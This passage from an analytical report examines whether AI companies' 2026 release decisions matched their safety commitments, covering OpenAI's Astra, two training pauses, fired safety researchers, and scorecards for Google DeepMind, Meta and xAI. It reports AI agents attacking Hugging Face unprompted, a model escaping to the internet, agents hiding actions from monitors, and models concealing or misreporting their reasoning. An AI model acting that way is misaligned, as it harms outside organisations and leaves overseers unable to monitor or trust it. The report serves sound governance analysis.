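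The release broke the framework if OpenAI kept developing Astra without a Critical standard, or if the safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's August controls may have amounted to such a standard. But OpenAI writes the standard, decides whether it has met it and can then end the halt, so outsiders have little to check and the verdict is "cannot be told".

Some of what OpenAI did is still evidence of restraint. It could have argued that the tests were inconclusive and kept the lower rating. It also reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find flaws in their own systems. The limits targeted the danger OpenAI had named. But OpenAI still planned to offer the rest of the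 model to ordinary paying customers within days, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

### Whether the July attack was already Critical

OpenAI said Astra took no part in the attack and that the company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were in fact Critical, the halt should have begun in July.

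Under the framework, a model can qualify as Critical in two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, which a single break-in cannot show. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. What happened in July is closer to the second, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

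But the definition of High already includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The rating therefore depends on how well protected Hugging Face was and how novel the attack was, and the framework gives no measure of either. The framework also rates models one at a time, and the definition doesn't clearly cover hundreds of copies working together, which may be able to do something that no single copy can.

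OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This matters to whether customers were in danger, but it can't settle the rating, because under the framework OpenAI measures a model's capability using a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds.

### The second pause and a model held back

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed on 1 October. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused in response to something its models had done.

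OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

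Neither pause was a release decision. The best evidence about releases is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

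OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, including the risk that the model causes severe harm by itself. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical, so the rule required OpenAI to hold it back unless it judged the safeguards good enough. OpenAI held it back, which matched its stated safety beliefs.

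It also counts against the view that competition decides releases, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 less than a week earlier. But OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with an outdated product.

| Release decision in 2026 | Earlier statement that applied | What came shortly before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners, June | None that required it | Concern at the White House | Cannot be told |
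| GPT-6 Astra released with limits, September | Critical rule in the framework | The July attack | Cannot be told |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | Ban on release without adequate safeguards | A second escape and Altman's call for pacing | Match |

### Agreement below the top

The staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" also followed the attack. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the more than 1,200 signatories worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had helped to shape the petition's wording, so by the end of July, before the company announced its first pause, he and hundreds of its employees agreed that the industry should be able to slow down together.

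People inside the companies may have been worried even earlier. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who noticed attitudes shifting in June among the people he knew at AI companies. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and results from internal tests. This is one man's impression, but if he is right, the attack confirmed a fear that was already spreading.

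A more specific agreement concerned chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Human and automated monitors read it to catch models planning to cheat. Over the summer, employees at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason longer while writing less down. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a proposal that companies avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. He said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and understood that senior people supported the work.

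Pachocki shared the concern, calling the ability to monitor models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". On 1 September, The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". But Korbak and colleagues mention a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, and Tomek Korbak had worked to identify the cause of that drop.

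The leaders and the safety researchers agreed on the danger and on an industry-wide remedy, but OpenAI made no public promise to hold back a model that was harder to monitor. Monitorability is not one of the capabilities the framework tracks, so the agreement did not limit Astra.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI then dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the news broke on 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the July attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside inquiry.

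The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had drafted a similar proposal on monitorability and was helping METR with its inquiry. Security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

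The two sides disagree about the reasons:

- OpenAI said the researchers had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It said Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the only reason.
- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.
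- Balesni said he had received permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.
- Wang said OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked, and then fired her for using it. She had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

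None of the three received a written explanation, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. That wording suggests the contact with METR was at least part of OpenAI's case against them.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. The researchers also had a legitimate reason to talk to outsiders, because companies can't agree to avoid a dangerous design without discussing it. Because the evidence is private, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its secrets, punishing dissent or both.

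In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and let staff work openly with other safety organisations. A research leader replied in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, but three of the people who had pushed hardest for these policies had lost their jobs.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. If that is true, staff might seem more united behind OpenAI's next release than the last only because they are afraid to object. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so by 22 October, when METR and Redwood reported on their pilot review, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

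### What employees told Axios

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be sold safely, according to more than two dozen sources. Researchers said some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to the people checking. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

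The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarised this as a split between researchers and management, but the insiders described in the original article also disagreed with one another. The original article gives no estimate of how many employees held each view, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist.

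OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. One was the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mills also cites public warnings from Altman and others. So the employees' complaint was more that their leaders might not act on the risk than that they denied it.

One option under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies. This would count as restraint in a tally of release decisions, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company could still use the model to do research and build its successor, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

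### A common limit without a number

Two days before Mills's article, Pachocki (2026) made the most detailed proposal yet from an OpenAI leader. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct token a probability of *p*₁ the first time, *p*₂ the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then:

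perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For example, if a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, its uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. Skills in mathematics and hacking emerged over the same range, so a small change in the score can accompany a large change in a model's abilities.

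Pachocki wanted companies to commit to limits based partly on this score, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman backed him, calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

This agreement was closer to a rule than anything the two had said in September. But Pachocki named no first limit or date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say what the milestone would be or who would enforce the limits. OpenAI could release any model the next day without contradicting the proposal. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's only immediate sacrifice was to publish its own scores, which Pachocki acknowledged would help competitors see where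 it stood.

### Industries that changed after accidents

Other industries have also governed themselves more strictly after an accident made a known danger hard to dismiss. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that the utilities had a strong reason to police one another because an accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

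The chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. But in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's American members were not reducing their toxic emissions any faster than other chemical companies. The programme did not punish members that ignored it, whereas a federal regulator backed the nuclear institute.

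So accidents may persuade an industry to adopt rules without ensuring that companies follow them. These cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out industries that carried on as before after a disaster. Restraint doesn't always require an accident, either. In 1974, biologists halted some genetic experiments before anyone had been harmed.

### Incidents, agreement and outside pressure

Incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses. Each pause came soon after an incident, and each set of new controls addressed what had just gone wrong. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in thinking at AI companies. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training in August, after its own models had broken into other organisations.

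The number of incidents can't fully explain which company paused first, though. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI announced a pause first, and at the time Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more because of its scale.

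Agreement among the leaders is a weaker explanation for the timing. Altman had warned of extinction since at least 2015, and in 2023 he signed a public statement about it with Sutskever, but neither warning led OpenAI to stop training. A belief held for a decade cannot by itself explain why the pause came in August. Their belief may still have affected how strongly OpenAI responded, because executives who thought the danger absurd could have fixed the flaw, apologised to Hugging Face and continued training.

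In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, Axios reported. He published this three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so it can't explain how OpenAI handled that launch. His statement could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which came after both leaders had publicly committed to caution. But that decision also followed a second escape and bad test results, which may have been enough to shelve the model under the company's own rules.

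Outside pressure began before the attack. The Information reported that Altman told staff in June that OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It described such limited launches as a new normal after the Trump administration's clash with Anthropic. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the difficulty of reassuring governments about safety while promising investors rapid growth. But Washington's pressure was inconsistent. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed such calls as a "hoax", so OpenAI's second pause can hardly have been an attempt to please him.

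Incidents are harder to separate from the pressure they create. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could complain to a regulator, a court or a newspaper. According to OpenAI, the second pause began on the day of the escape, before the public knew about it. That suggests the company wasn't simply reacting to bad publicity, though its leaders had good reason to expect some after July.

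A long period without incidents would help to separate these explanations. If OpenAI kept its monitoring in place and continued to hold back models that failed its tests, even while rivals launched theirs, agreement or the rules would look more important than they did in 2026. If it relaxed its controls as the memory of July faded, that would suggest its restraint had come mainly from the incidents.

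## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under the same competition

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same customers and researchers, but their leaders differ. At Google, scientists who fear a catastrophe work for a parent company whose chief executive worries about investing too little in AI. Meta's leaders have mostly considered talk of extinction overblown. At xAI, one man who warns of catastrophe has the final say.

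### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Altman and Sutskever.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for limits on what their new owner could do. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that an agreement made at the time of the sale gave an ethics board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. According to *Time*, Google also promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful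 AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. The next year Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He meant financial risk, but he has also said that the underlying risk of a catastrophe is fairly high. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer. He and Pichai may therefore disagree more about how fast to move than about the danger.

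The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Hassabis has also said he would support a pause if other companies and countries stopped too. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar offers with the same condition. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google could halt a release independently of the company's executives. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but it is unclear whether he could hold back a model that Pichai wanted to launch.

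### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models, including the results of safety tests. It made a similar promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

Google published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests) about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, Time reported that 60 British legislators had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and told Time that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

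Google had called the March version experimental and published both cards before declaring the model generally available in June. Neither promise included a deadline or specified whether it covered experimental versions, so the verdict is "cannot be told". But anyone with a Google account could use the model within days of the launch, and a safety report is much less useful after the public has faced the risks it describes. The missing information also mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for hacking.

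The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes a better-documented release that August, of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasoned for longer before answering. Google reported that the model might have reached the early warning level for helping people with few resources make weapons of mass destruction. Google's Frontier Safety Framework required a response plan when a model reached such a level. Google added safeguards while it was still assessing the risk, so this release matches the company's stated beliefs.

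The framework had become weaker by then. In the first version, from 2024, Google said that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other measures to keep the model below the dangerous level. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that later versions had in effect voided the commitment to pause.

### Thirteen days of restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon

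Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the company's next major model on 30 September 2026. His *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". At first, only vetted security experts could use it. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that during early testing, Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. An attacker could have used the same ability to steal patients' data.

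Argon's first users got access through a scheme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as a head start for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google also gave the US government early access. It said it would use the testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before giving more people access, and it gave no date for a public release.

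That release came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google published its documentation much faster than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained the company's approach the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, assesses the model under the Frontier Safety Framework and covers independent external tests.

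No known earlier public promise required a restricted launch, so the verdict is "cannot be told". The thirteen-day restriction may have been long enough to fix particular weaknesses that the testers found. It was also short enough that Google lost very little by it, and its rivals had already done the same. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* compares the launch with that of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public for much longer.

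### Why Meta's consistency is not caution

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes. In 2017 he called people irresponsible for talking up doomsday scenarios about AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was even more dismissive of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg committed Meta to publishing the weights of its models. He argued that open models would be safer because many people could inspect them and no single company would hold all the power. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, which matched this belief.

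Supporters of consensus would predict this, since leaders who agreed with one another did what they had said they would do. But a release that matches a company's stated beliefs can still be reckless if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose one company thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe and releases ten dangerous models. A second company promises never to release a dangerous model, but releases one and holds back nine. Only the second company has acted against its stated beliefs, although it has released far fewer dangerous models. Meta also couldn't withdraw an open model if its leaders turned out to be wrong about it.

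Zuckerberg became more guarded in July 2025. In a memo on superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. But he told investors the same day that some models were getting too large for most outsiders to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Either safety or commercial motives could lead Meta to keep its best models closed, because the most capable models are usually both the most dangerous and the most valuable. The two motives would lead to different decisions only for a model that was valuable but harmless, or dangerous but of little commercial use.

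The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noticed that Meta had taken the risks of advanced AI more seriously since a change of leadership. Meta hired Alexandr Wang to run its AI work in June 2025, and LeCun left later that year. However, Zuckerberg was in control throughout, and he wrote the memo himself. His views may have changed first and led him to choose new colleagues.

It is also uncertain how far Meta's leaders ever agreed. The reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, so people with doubts may have kept them private.

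In September 2026, while Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security. Delaying the model is consistent with opposing a common slowdown if he thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait. Meta's framework would have required the delay if the company had rated the model high-risk, but no such rating is publicly known, so the verdict is "cannot be told". Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay as a safety measure, because doing so supported his case against a common slowdown.

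### Musk and Grok

Disagreement among leaders can't explain a mismatch at xAI, because nobody there can overrule Musk. He has put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10 to 20%. He incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

When he introduced xAI that July, Musk argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. If he believes this, he can fear a catastrophe and still want to launch Grok, xAI's model, as soon as possible, since his theory doesn't call for the tests, thresholds and delays that safety frameworks require.

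But xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the lack of documentation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

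The final framework and a model card for Grok 4 appeared in August, six weeks after the launch. Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4 as an example of a company failing to follow its own framework, because xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results. On that reading, the release is a mismatch. They add that Grok 4's hacking scores exceeded specific capability thresholds in the draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version. On this account, the release looks like a match only after xAI changed its rules. But the draft covered only future models not yet in development, so xAI could argue that it never applied to Grok 4.

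The final framework did include one limit that fits Musk's own theory. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4's rate was 43%. Grok 4.1, which xAI released with a model card in November 2025, reached 49% in its reasoning mode. That release met the limit, but a model that is dishonest in almost half of these tests poorly fits the aim of building a truth-seeking AI.

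The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing in 2026, such as a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found that its framework didn't connect breaching a threshold to a decision about release. They gave xAI an F for current harms, partly because people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children.

Competition explains xAI's haste better than Musk's beliefs about risk do, because xAI started years after its rivals. If his beliefs had determined its releases, his warnings should have made xAI one of the most careful companies. Musk may also be acting on his belief that AI will arrive anyway, despite his fears.

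| Decision | Earlier statement that applied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Promises to report safety tests | Cannot be told |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Google's framework | Match |
| Gemini 4 Argon restricted, September 2026 | None known to require it | Cannot be told |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Zuckerberg's commitment to open models | Match |
| Muse model delayed, 2026 | Meta's framework, if the model was high-risk | Cannot be told |
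| Grok 4, July 2025 | Promise to share test results | Mismatch, on one reading |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Limit on dishonesty | Match, narrowly |

### What experts agreed companies should do

People who work on AI safety agree on far more than these releases might suggest. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Equally large majorities supported outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

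The 41 people who did not reply may have been less supportive. But even if all of them had opposed risk assessments, 50 of the 92 (54%) would still have been in favour.

By 2023, experts inside and outside the companies broadly agreed on some of the precautions needed for a release. Google and xAI still did not publish their tests on time two years later, though most of the respondents had no say over releases.

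### Three scorecards

Wang and colleagues scored Google at 77% and Meta at 67% on their promises to the White House. xAI had not signed on. Google was one of only two companies to get the point for empowering trust and safety teams, because it had made their assessments part of its pre-launch process.

Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta also scored zero on protecting model weights, though it has less to protect because it gives away the weights of its main models.

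The scores involve some judgement. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 points, or 76%, before the whole team discussed the rest.

Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, compared with 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. Meta did slightly better than Google DeepMind because it described in more detail how a catastrophe might happen, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's written rules were slightly firmer even though its leaders worried less about extinction, but a gap of one percentage point is too small to mean much.

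The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index assesses more than companies' promises. It uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Each of the seven reviewers graded the nine companies in the areas that reviewer knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. No company scored above a C+ overall.

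Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, three Chinese companies with open models also ranked in the bottom half. But two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than xAI, so openness alone can't explain the rankings.

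The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, and the five that answered ranked in the top five. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be only 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving the reviewers more evidence. In either case, a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as carelessness.

### What the rankings follow

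| Company | Leaders' views of catastrophic risk | White House promises | Seoul frameworks | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Largely agreed that it is serious | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Concerned, but often in conflict | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Laboratory heads worried, parent company keen to invest | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Mostly agreed that it is exaggerated, until recently | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
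| xAI | One owner, who thinks it is serious | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

Agreement among leaders does not explain these rankings. Anthropic's leaders largely agree and the company ranks high, but Meta and xAI rank low, even though Meta's leaders also mostly agreed and only one person's views matter at xAI. OpenAI had the worst dispute of the five companies, yet it ranks first or second on every scorecard.

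Stated concern is a slightly better predictor. Meta's leaders have expressed the least concern, and Meta scores below Anthropic and OpenAI on all three. But Musk has warned of catastrophe for longer than most of his competitors, and xAI ranks last of the five wherever it has a score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a similar gap at Google between what Hassabis says in public and how the company behaves towards regulators. They concluded that leaders' reassuring words are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

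Money doesn't explain the ranking either. Google and Meta are far richer than Anthropic and score lower. Apple, one of the world's most valuable companies, came last in the White House study, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54% by copying the best practice that any competitor had already written down for each criterion. Google and Meta could surely afford to write better rules.

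These comparisons cover only five companies, and two of the scorecards are not fully independent. The Safety Index's section on frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. All three scorecards mostly measure how much a company promises and publishes, not whether its releases matched its stated beliefs.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before Google announced Argon, executives including Pichai and Amodei signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to oversee the risks of their own AI systems. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Trump called the accord morally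 binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Under the accord, all five AI developers have the same promise to keep from the same day, which makes them easier to compare. Safety Index reviewers had found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI, so both companies would have to change something to comply. Outsiders can check whether each company has appointed an auditor and set up a committee.

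It will be less useful for judging releases. A company could appoint an excellent auditor, learn that its new model is dangerous and release it anyway without breaking the accord, because the accord doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.
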